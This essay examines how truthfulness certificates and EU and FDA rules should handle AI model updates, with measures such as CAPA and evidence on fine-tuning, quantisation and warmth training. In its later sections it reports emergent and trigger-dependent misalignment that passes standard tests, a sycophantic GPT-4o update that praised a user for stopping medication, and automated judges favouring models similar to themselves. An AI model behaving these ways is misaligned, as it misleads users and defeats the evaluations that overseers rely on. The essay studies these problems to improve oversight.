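The *Blue Guide*'s condition about hazard and risk has no direct counterpart in Article 3(23), where the test is only whether the change affects compliance. An unplanned update that made a system more accurate and no more dangerous might therefore avoid a new assessment under the guide but need one under a literal reading of the Act. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

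A substantial modification leads to a complete new conformity assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, however, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, and updates the technical documentation only where the change has an impact. The guide isn't binding, but the Act borrows its concept of substantial modification, so there is a good case for applying the same rule to AI.

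How much this saves depends on the update. If the medicines assistant's operator replaced the language model, the change could affect any answer, so all 2,000 questions would need new answers and new judgements. Evidence about record-keeping or staff training might still be valid. If the operator replaced only the leaflets for 40 heart medicines, most of the old answers might also still be valid, provided that the new leaflets didn't displace the right passages in searches about other drugs. The *Blue Guide* permits the provider to reuse evidence about unaffected aspects. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees raised the problem of identifying those aspects, which the *Blue Guide* doesn't solve.

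### Updates that are hard to classify

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, adds their performance reviews and attendance records, and introduces a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the initial assessment anticipated all these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system.

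He then changes one thing at a time, and the answers become less certain:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
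- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's predictive accuracy.

Schnurr leaves these cases open. Extending the system to a wider range of vacancies looks like a substantial modification if its original purpose was limited to entry-level jobs, since the tests covered no others. Using new weights looks like a foreseen change if the vendor assessed the whole range of settings it offers, but not if it tested only the defaults. Retraining on data of the same kind is the easiest change to plan for, because the vendor can set the test and the acceptable differences between groups in advance.

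The model replacement matters most for truthfulness certificates, since operators of language-model products rely on models that other companies update. According to Schnurr, whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or the exception for learning systems covers it. The exception hardly applies, because a vendor that installs a new model isn't running a system that adapts automatically. In the initial assessment, the vendor could have planned for a new model in general terms, but it couldn't have tested one that didn't exist yet. At most, it could have specified the test that any replacement must pass.

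A planned update can also cause trouble in other systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set patients' alarm thresholds on the ward, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. A fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds. The provider of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on newer data, as its change plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients.

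A given risk score now means something different, and the other systems may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their providers validated them. Suppose an elderly patient who would once have been classed as high-risk is now classed as medium-risk. The ward system gives her looser thresholds, which its developers chose for patients the old version classed as medium-risk, so its warning could come too late. The hospital's combined system now carries a different risk, though perhaps no provider has made a substantial modification.

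The medicines assistant is in the same position as the ward system if its operator rents the language model from a supplier. The supplier may plan an update that the operator doesn't expect. The assistant's change plan would have to cover suppliers' changes, and the operator would need advance notice of them. Article 25(4) could help if the assistant were high-risk, because it requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

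### Broad plans and accumulated small updates

Planned changes do not count as substantial modifications, so a provider has a reason to cover many possible changes in its first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. The more changes the assessment covers, the fewer new assessments the provider and its customers will face later.

A broad assessment can be useful, since a provider that tests every setting it offers gives customers better evidence than one that tests only the defaults. It becomes a problem when the description covers more than the evidence supports. Annex IV offers some protection by requiring the provider to explain how the system will stay compliant through the changes. But where the provider assesses itself, nobody else checks that explanation before the system goes on sale.

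Several small updates may together amount to a substantial modification. If six updates each raised the medicines assistant's false-answer rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would rise from 4.0% to 5.8%, though the provider might reasonably have classed each update as minor. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for this, as a safeguard in case a permissive approach to individual updates undermines the rules. He says the Commission should weigh the check against the extra compliance work.

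The extra work could be modest compared with repeating the full test after every update. Suppose the operator updates the assistant every month and tests each update on 300 questions. With one full test of 2,000 questions a year, it would need 5,600 judged answers a year, compared with 24,000 if it repeated the full test every month. The check would be much harder to justify for a system that changes only once or twice a year.

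### The position in late 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It did not change Articles 3(23), 15 or 43(4), or point 2(f) of Annex IV.

The rules will apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment in which its provider could plan changes. Its first significant redesign would then make all the requirements apply at once. Some providers may prefer to leave such systems unchanged, even when an update would make them more accurate.

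Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. These were still forthcoming in June 2026 and do not appear to have been published since. The draft guidelines that the Commission released in May cover only whether a system is high-risk, with guidance on providers' obligations to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

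The closest official guidance concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. That law defines substantial modification with the same structure as the AI Act. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the draft guidance, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever made or commissioned the change becomes its manufacturer. For software updates, the draft's test was whether the update introduced new or greater risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. Relevant signs included new threat vectors, new attack scenarios, and a change in the likelihood or impact of known risks.

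The European Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. Its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, describes the guidance as non-binding and lists substantial modification among its subjects. The main obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027.

A certifier could adapt the draft's questions to truthfulness by asking whether an update gives the system new ways to make false statements, or makes known kinds more frequent or more harmful. Connecting the medicines assistant to the open web would clearly give it a new way, because it could repeat claims from unreliable pages. A new model version is harder to judge by reasoning alone. An engineer can often see from the code that a patch opens no new network connection, but can't tell from the weights whether the model will misstate more drug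 interactions.

### The EU rules and the FDA plan compared

| Point | FDA change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Optional plan, submitted with the device | Part of the conformity assessment and technical documentation |
| Who approves the envelope | The FDA | Usually the provider itself for Annex III uses; an independent assessor for many Annex I products and some biometric systems |
| What the plan must specify | Each change, its data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release, plus the risks of the changes alone and together | The changes and their effect on performance, in detail, and the technical solutions that maintain compliance |
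| What must stay fixed | Intended use, and generally the indications for use | The intended purpose that the provider assessed |
| Who can read about planned changes | The public, in a summary | Deployers, in the instructions for use; authorities, in the technical documentation |
| Change within the plan | No new submission | No new conformity assessment, on the likely reading of Article 3(23) |
| Planned change that misses its limits | The maker records the failure and leaves the change out | No specific procedure; a released version beyond the assessed limits may be a substantial modification |
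| Change outside the plan | New submission if the change crosses the ordinary thresholds | New conformity assessment if the change affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| Small changes that add up | The maker compares each version with the original device | No specific rule; Schnurr suggests a periodic check |

The difference in approval matters most in practice. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague change before the maker relies on it. For most uses in Annex III, a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) would normally examine the provider's envelope only after the system was in use. By then the provider may have released several versions based on its own reading of "planned".

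Suppose a provider wants advance permission to adopt each new version of a supplier's language model. The FDA might well refuse such an open-ended change. Under the AI Act, the provider could include the replacement in its own assessment and explain how it would keep the system compliant. Article 3(23) doesn't specify how much the new model can differ from the old one and still be covered by that explanation.

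## Measuring how far an updated model differs from the certified one

The EU's test for a substantial modification doesn't carry over to general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own systems. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found little they could use in the Act's definition, Article 3(23). The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views are their own. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose for an update to alter, and checking whether it still complies with the law doesn't measure how much it has changed. They thought only one part of the definition might be useful, the idea that a provider could foresee certain kinds and amounts of change and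 prepare for them.

Unlike the medicines assistant, the language model inside it has no purpose, so the model's certifier needs another way to decide when a new version is different enough to matter. The certifier could look at how much effort went into the change, what type of change it was, or how far the answers differ.

### Thresholds based on computing effort

The European Commission (2025) measures a modification by the effort put into it. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission wants this to happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models). Its indicative criterion is training compute, the number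 of arithmetical operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

The Commission's annex gives an approximation for many language models:

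compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

One model in the annex has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and was trained on 36 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which comes to about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) usually leaves the number of parameters the same, so a modifier would need to train on another 12 trillion tokens to use a third as many operations.

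Suppose the medicines assistant's operator fine-tunes this model on 20,000 sample answers of 500 tokens each, written to sound friendlier and more decisive. Training on these 10 million tokens uses less than a three-millionth of the original compute. If the sample answers leave out qualifications such as "unless you have kidney disease", the assistant may learn to leave them out too, and many of its answers could become false.

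Some changes need no training, such as a new system prompt or document collection. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, is another, and Pacchiardi and colleagues mark compute as inapplicable to it. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank ways of customising a model from light to heavy and put retrieval from a company's own documents near the light end. But one of their examples of harm is a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals and endangers workers.

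A compute threshold can also be too strict. Training on 13 trillion tokens of computer code would exceed it, even if the model's answers about medicines hardly changed.

Another limitation of the threshold for certificates is that it doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version made this explicit. If the assistant's supplier retrains the model and changes half its answers, the guidelines still treat it as the same model.

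None of this makes the threshold a bad rule for deciding who has to document what, which is its purpose. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold, and the Commission expected few modifications to do so at first. Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude but consider the alternatives crude as well. They would combine compute with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risks. For a truthfulness certificate, the decision would have to rest almost entirely on that assessment.

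The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and doesn't appear to have revised them since. It formally adopted them that November, according to *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary by the Italian legal site BioDiritto. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has said its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

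### Thresholds based on the type of change

A certifier could instead sort updates by what the developer did. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes this for general-purpose models. The article is on the OECD's AI policy site but gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. It draws on 143 changelogs (developers' notes on their updates) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorts the updates into eight types. By its assessment, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety and security.

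Their proposal has three levels:

- Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring the model to new platforms should lead to a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have a simplified assessment or none.
- Regulators should encourage updates that improve safety.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows lighter treatment of some models derived from ones the developer has already assessed. One argument by analogy is that an update that neither raises capabilities nor weakens safety features shouldn't restart the whole assessment.

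Matching the amount of scrutiny to the update makes sense, and a change plan for a certificate would do the same. But the 61.1% figure counts updates that could raise systemic risk, as judged from developers' own descriptions. It doesn't measure the updates' actual effects, and systemic risk is different from false statements about medicines.

The article's main example also shows how classifying changes by type can fail. OpenAI had recently withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication after a spiritual awakening, the model replied that it was proud of them. A change in manner like this doesn't expand capabilities, add features or reach a new platform, so it could easily count as minor. The authors acknowledge that defining and measuring changes correctly is the hard part.

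Pacchiardi and colleagues also classify changes, but by whether the changes can alter the model's behaviour. They count fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing parts of the network) and unlearning (removing information) as changes that can, and a new file format or new hardware as changes that can't, provided the outputs stay identical. They place prompts, tools and sampling methods in neither group, because these don't change the underlying model. They also exclude a chatbot's memory of its user, which in their view only changes the model's input.

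That boundary suits a study of models, but the certificate covers a configuration, including the system prompt. If the assistant's operator adds "answer in one sentence" to that prompt, the certified configuration changes, even though the model hasn't changed in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sense. The certifier can still apply their behavioural measures to the whole assistant, because these require only the answers or scores from before and after the change.

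### Distance between capability profiles

One of those measures compares capability profiles. The evaluator estimates a model's level in four broad cognitive domains, using questions graded by difficulty, and then calculates a distance between the old levels and the new ones. The study considers two main ways of doing this:

- the sum of the differences, also called the L1 distance
- the largest single difference, also called the L∞ distance

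Suppose four updates each lower a different capability by 0.3. The differences between the final model and the original sum to 1.2, but the largest is only 0.3. If a single update instead lowers one capability by 0.9 and leaves the others alone, both measures are 0.9. A limit of 1.0 on the sum would catch the four small declines but miss the single large one, while a limit of 0.5 on the largest difference would catch only the large one.

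Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it can add up over successive updates. If no update reverses an earlier change to any capability, the distances between successive versions add up to exactly the distance from the original. If an update does reverse a change, they add up to more. For example, a capability that falls by 0.3 and then recovers adds 0.6 to the total, even though it ends up where it started. The total is therefore a cautious estimate of how far a model has moved, since it is never less than the distance from the original.

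Neither distance records the direction of a change, so an improvement of 0.3 counts the same as a decline of 0.3, although a certifier would want to count only the declines.

The certifier could also replace the four capabilities with false-answer rates for different kinds of question. Suppose an update raises the medicines assistant's rate from 7% to 10% on the 500 questions about contraindications and lowers it from 3% to 2% on the other 1,500. The total stays at 80 false answers, but the largest increase is three percentage points, and it affects the people most at risk of taking a drug they shouldn't.

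Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to comparing individual answers because general-purpose models have to handle a wide range of tasks, and because profiles can predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of question. The first reason doesn't apply to a truthfulness certificate, which covers one domain. They also say that comparing individual answers is the better way to find narrow changes.

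### The same error rate with different errors

Suppose the certifier asks the old and new versions of the assistant the same 2,000 questions. Each gets 80 wrong, but they have only 40 errors in common.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,880 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 40 |

The error rate is 4.0% before and after the update, but forty answers changed from right to wrong and forty from wrong to right.

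Error consistency expresses this overlap as a single number. It starts from observed agreement, the share of questions on which both versions are right or both are wrong. Here that is (1,880 + 40) / 2,000 = 0.96. That looks high, but two accurate systems agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. With unrelated errors, the expected agreement would be:

0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232

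Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

(0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) ≈ 0.48

A value of 1 would mean the two versions fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. The value here is 0.48, so the overlap is only about halfway between chance and a perfect match, even though the certificate's headline figure hasn't changed.

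### What CAPA adds

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. If the correct maximum dose is 8 tablets a day, and the old version gave 6 while the new one gives 40, the measure shows no change.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that distinguishes different mistakes and also takes account of how confident a model is in each option. They called it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, and designed it for multiple-choice questions. It has the same overall form as error consistency:

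CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the observed agreement, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the results for each question, and averages over all questions. If the old version gives three options 70%, 20% and 10%, and the new one gives them 60%, 10% and 30%, the agreement on that question is:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47

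This is the chance that the two versions would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the old and new versions give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then:

expected = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1)

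The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on the same wrong answer, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show.

The assistant writes free text, so there are no options to assign probabilities to. Goel and colleagues suggest treating each answer as certain and the number of possible wrong answers as unlimited, which removes the second term. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this version. In the example, it gives 0.49 if the 40 shared errors are identical mistakes and 0.23 if all 40 are different. Someone would still have to decide when two wrong answers about a drug count as the same mistake.

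Most of the evidence for CAPA comes from comparing separate models, not versions of one model before and after an update. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions, and the judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Similar models still received higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

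These models are old, and a judge with access to the official product information may be less biased. But the finding still matters for certificates that rely on automated judges, because an update that made the assistant more like its judge could improve its measured truthfulness without making its answers truer.

### Which measure a certificate should use

Both versions give 80 false answers, so nothing has changed by the certificate's measure. A member of the public who asks the new version a single question has the same 4% chance of getting a false answer as before, so the average is the right thing to certify for such users.

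Suppose a pharmacy's staff checked the assistant's answers to their 50 most common questions, found them all correct, and now rely on them without checking again. The new version gets 40 of the 1,920 questions that the old one answered correctly wrong, or about 2%. If the pharmacy's questions are typical, one of its 50 checked answers is now likely to be false, and the certificate gives the staff no reason to look for it.

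A certificate should therefore keep the false-answer rate as its main claim. After each update, the certifier should also report how many answers became wrong and have pharmacists read those answers for serious mistakes. A strict limit on newly wrong answers would be a poor substitute for the overall rate, because it could block an update that corrects 60 answers and makes 25 others wrong.

The number of newly wrong answers is also easier to interpret than error consistency or CAPA. If both versions had got 400 answers wrong instead of 80, and 40 of the new version's errors were still new, error consistency would be about 0.88 instead of 0.48, but the new errors would mislead the same number of people. Adjusting for accuracy is useful for studying how alike two models are, but it obscures the harm a certifier cares about.

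The certifier has to allow for the assistant's ordinary variability, whichever measure it chooses. Many language models word their answers differently each time, and some answers change from right to wrong without any update. Asking the old version the same questions twice would show how much of this to expect. If 30 answers became wrong between two runs of the old version, 40 becoming wrong after an update would be much less alarming than if none had.

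Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set numerical thresholds for profiles or for individual answers. They regard choosing them as a policy decision that would benefit from data on how many modified models would count as new under each threshold.

### Predicting the change from the size of the update

Testing behaviour costs money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxy metrics, facts about the update that might predict its effect. They list the update's monetary cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and how strongly the update alters the model, measured for example by the number of parameters changed.

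They found no general relationship that a regulator could already use between these figures and a model's behaviour. Different fine-tuning methods can have the same effect while using very different amounts of compute. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them, so a small amount of training may do more damage than the same amount could repair. This is a further reason to distrust a compute threshold for a truthfulness certificate.

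The study proposes experiments to test which proxies work. For quantisation, a researcher would reduce several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, measure how far each model's capability profile moved, and check whether the number of bits predicted the movement. If it did, the regulator could set a limit in bits that corresponded to an acceptable change in behaviour. The study describes this procedure but doesn't carry it out.

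A certifier could run the same experiment with false-answer rates in place of capability profiles. The result might justify a smaller test for a well-understood change to a familiar model, but it would be weaker evidence about a new model with a different design.

### Prediction before an update and testing after it

Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that lets a provider calculate, before releasing a model, the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon. They argued that, for deep learning in general, there is no guarantee that anyone can predict the effect of training on new data before seeing the data.

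If they are right, a certifier can't promise that every fine-tune on fewer than 10 million tokens will keep the false-answer rate below 5%. A change plan that allowed such updates without testing them would have no sound basis.

A developer can fine-tune a model, put questions to the new version before releasing it, and discard it if it fails, without having to predict the result. The FDA's change plans already work this way. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that it is hard to ensure in advance that a modified model will comply with the law. They are right about the modification itself, but their doubt doesn't extend to testing an update once it exists, so a provider can still ensure that it releases only versions that pass.

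This answer works only if there is time to test a change before it is used. A system that learns from each conversation and applies the lesson in the next one leaves no time for a test. Its operator would have to collect the changes and release them in batches, or accept that some users will see the new behaviour before anyone has tested it.

A certifier that retests only part of the domain is predicting that the rest hasn't changed, so the doubt about prediction applies to partial retests too. For a new set of leaflets, the certifier can partly check that prediction by running the assistant's search on all 2,000 original questions and seeing which ones now bring up different passages. There is no comparable check for fine-tuning, because a change to the weights could alter any answer. After a fine-tune, the certifier should draw its questions from the whole domain, even if the developer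 meant to change only the answers about heart medicines.

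## How different kinds of update affect truthfulness

A certifier can sensibly agree to a class of update in advance only if it knows roughly how such updates change a system's answers. An update's effects may be small and predictable, or they may vary but show up in a targeted test, which covers what the developer set out to change. An update may also change answers that the targeted test doesn't cover, in which case it can pass the test and still make the certificate false.

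Most experiments on updates measure error rates on public question sets, often with small open models. They are a better guide to the direction of an effect, and to where it appears, than to how many points the medicines assistant's false-answer rate would change.

### Teaching a model new facts

Suppose the medicines assistant's operator fine-tunes the language model on facts about newly approved drugs, so that it can answer questions about them from memory. The training may also make its answers about older drugs less accurate.

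Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect in a Google model fine-tuned on short factual questions. The researchers varied the share of questions that the model had never answered correctly in repeated attempts. The model learned these new facts slowly, and as it did, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. One version, trained only on new facts until it had learned them all, correctly answered 56% of the questions it had previously answered reliably. When the researchers stopped training early, the figure was 96%, but the model had learned few of the new facts.

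In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 facts that it already answered reliably and 8,000 new ones that it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had answered reliably before training. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

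They also found that self-distillation, which penalises a model during training for drifting away from the answers of an earlier version of itself, avoided most of the damage. The loss was only about two points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, standard training lowered its factual accuracy by 2.6 points, while self-distillation raised it by 3.1 points.

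Training a model on new facts damages some of its existing knowledge more than the rest. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real places. When they used random codes instead of names, it lost almost no existing knowledge, even after a million new facts. Medicines may be especially prone to this problem because related drugs often have similar names, such as lisinopril and ramipril. Adding facts about a new blood-pressure drug could do the most harm to answers about related drugs, though these experiments didn't involve drugs.

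The mix of new and familiar facts in the training data also affects truthfulness. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people and gave each a year of birth, year of death, subject studied and university. When every training example for one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on familiar examples of that attribute fell by more than half. Its accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell. Even a small amount of new material severely reduced accuracy when the training data contained nothing familiar of the same type, as in an update that added maximum doses for new drugs but included none for old ones. Adding a few familiar facts at the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. Most of these results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although the researchers repeated the main experiments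 on models of up to 32 billion.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more truthful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a method that sorts the claims in the training answers by whether the base model already contains that information, and adjusts the answers accordingly. Models trained this way made fewer false claims and kept their general abilities.

If the certifier asked only about the new drugs, it would probably record a success. The whole-domain sample it needs after any fine-tune should therefore include extra questions about drugs with similar names.

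### Narrow training with broad side effects

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the first demonstration, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and told users to electrocute themselves.

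Errors can slip into a medicines assistant's training data by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested the effect of wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In each field, the researchers wrote 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, and more of it than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are the ones a person checking training data by hand is most likely to miss.

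Misalignment and untruthfulness overlap only partly. A model that recommends violence is misaligned but may say nothing false. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including hallucination, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth). In their tests of eight open models and thirteen training datasets, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. A certifier therefore can't infer the rate of false answers from a general misalignment score.

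For twelve of the thirteen datasets in the same study, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with sound answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so narrow training seems dangerous mainly when the examples are bad.

Diluting the bad examples also appears to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half risky or incorrect advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one of the six then misbehaved significantly on unrelated questions, in 18% of its answers (± 8 points).

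However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such clean results. It examined three common remedies, including dilution with harmless data. Each could produce a model that passed the standard evaluation but still misbehaved as badly as an untreated one when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and the triggers were hard to predict. The other five models in *Activation Oracles* may have been sound, or the test questions may have lacked the right trigger.

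For the medicines certificate, a fresh sample of questions from the whole domain would catch general damage but miss a fault that appeared only when, say, a user pasted in a letter laid out like the ones in the training data. Checking the training data before the update would probably protect against such a fault better than asking more questions afterwards.

### Training for warmth and approval

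An operator may want the assistant to sound kinder without changing what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether that is possible. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

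The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question. Averaged over the five models, error rates rose by:

- 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions
- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions
- 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and other disinformation
- 4.9 points on trivia

The gap between the warm and original models averaged 7.4 points overall. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief.

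On standard tests, the warm models scored about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. An operator who relied on these tests would have concluded that only the tone had changed.

To test whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points above the original's to 13 points below. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause, although the two styles may differ in other ways. It is also unclear how often real users share their feelings when asking a factual question, and a commercial developer might use a more sophisticated, less harmful method.

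The certifier's own test would detect a change this large. If the medicines assistant's false-answer rate rose by five percentage points, a new sample of 2,000 questions would contain about 180 false answers instead of 80. A sample of real users' questions also includes questions from worried and mistaken users in their natural proportions, while a grid of standard questions about each drug leaves these out and could make the update look safer than it is.

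OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

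The checks before release gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of capability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Used more to track progress than to block a release |
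| Release test for sycophancy | None |

The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the developers had partly trained the update to win. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

OpenAI published no false-answer rates for the update, so it isn't clear from the incident how far truthfulness fell. The incident does show that testing each change separately isn't enough when a release contains several. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release.

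### Running the model at lower precision

Developers often store a model's weights in 16 bits each and may reduce this to 8 or 4 to save memory and money.

Reducing a model to 8-bit precision causes almost no average loss in benchmark scores. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that the 8-bit versions of five models stayed within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one model on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference of less than a tenth of a point.

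Very small models provide some contrary evidence. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invent software package names. For a model with half a billion parameters, the rate rose from 40.6% to 43.0% at 8-bit precision and rose sharply at 4-bit precision.

At 4 bits and below, the number of bits is no longer a reliable guide. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 reduced-precision versions of models from five families. They measured how much of each model's performance above random guessing survived. These are their results for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

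| Precision | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 101% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 bits | 71% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 bits, common sense | 55% | 85% | 94% |
| 3 bits, factual knowledge | 16% | 66% | 84% |

Pacchiardi and colleagues had hoped a regulator might be able to set a limit in bits. These results suggest that, below 8 bits, each model size would need its own limit. Each method of reducing precision would also need its own limit. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether statements were true. On statements that joined two claims with "and", Qwen2.5-14B scored 92% at full precision. It scored 74% with one 4-bit method and 93% with another.

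That drop was unusual. Most of the 4-bit models in the study stayed close to their originals on simple statements. When the models gave open-ended answers to questions that invite misconceptions, the truthful share fell by about three points for Llama 2 13B and by less than one point for Llama 3.1 8B.

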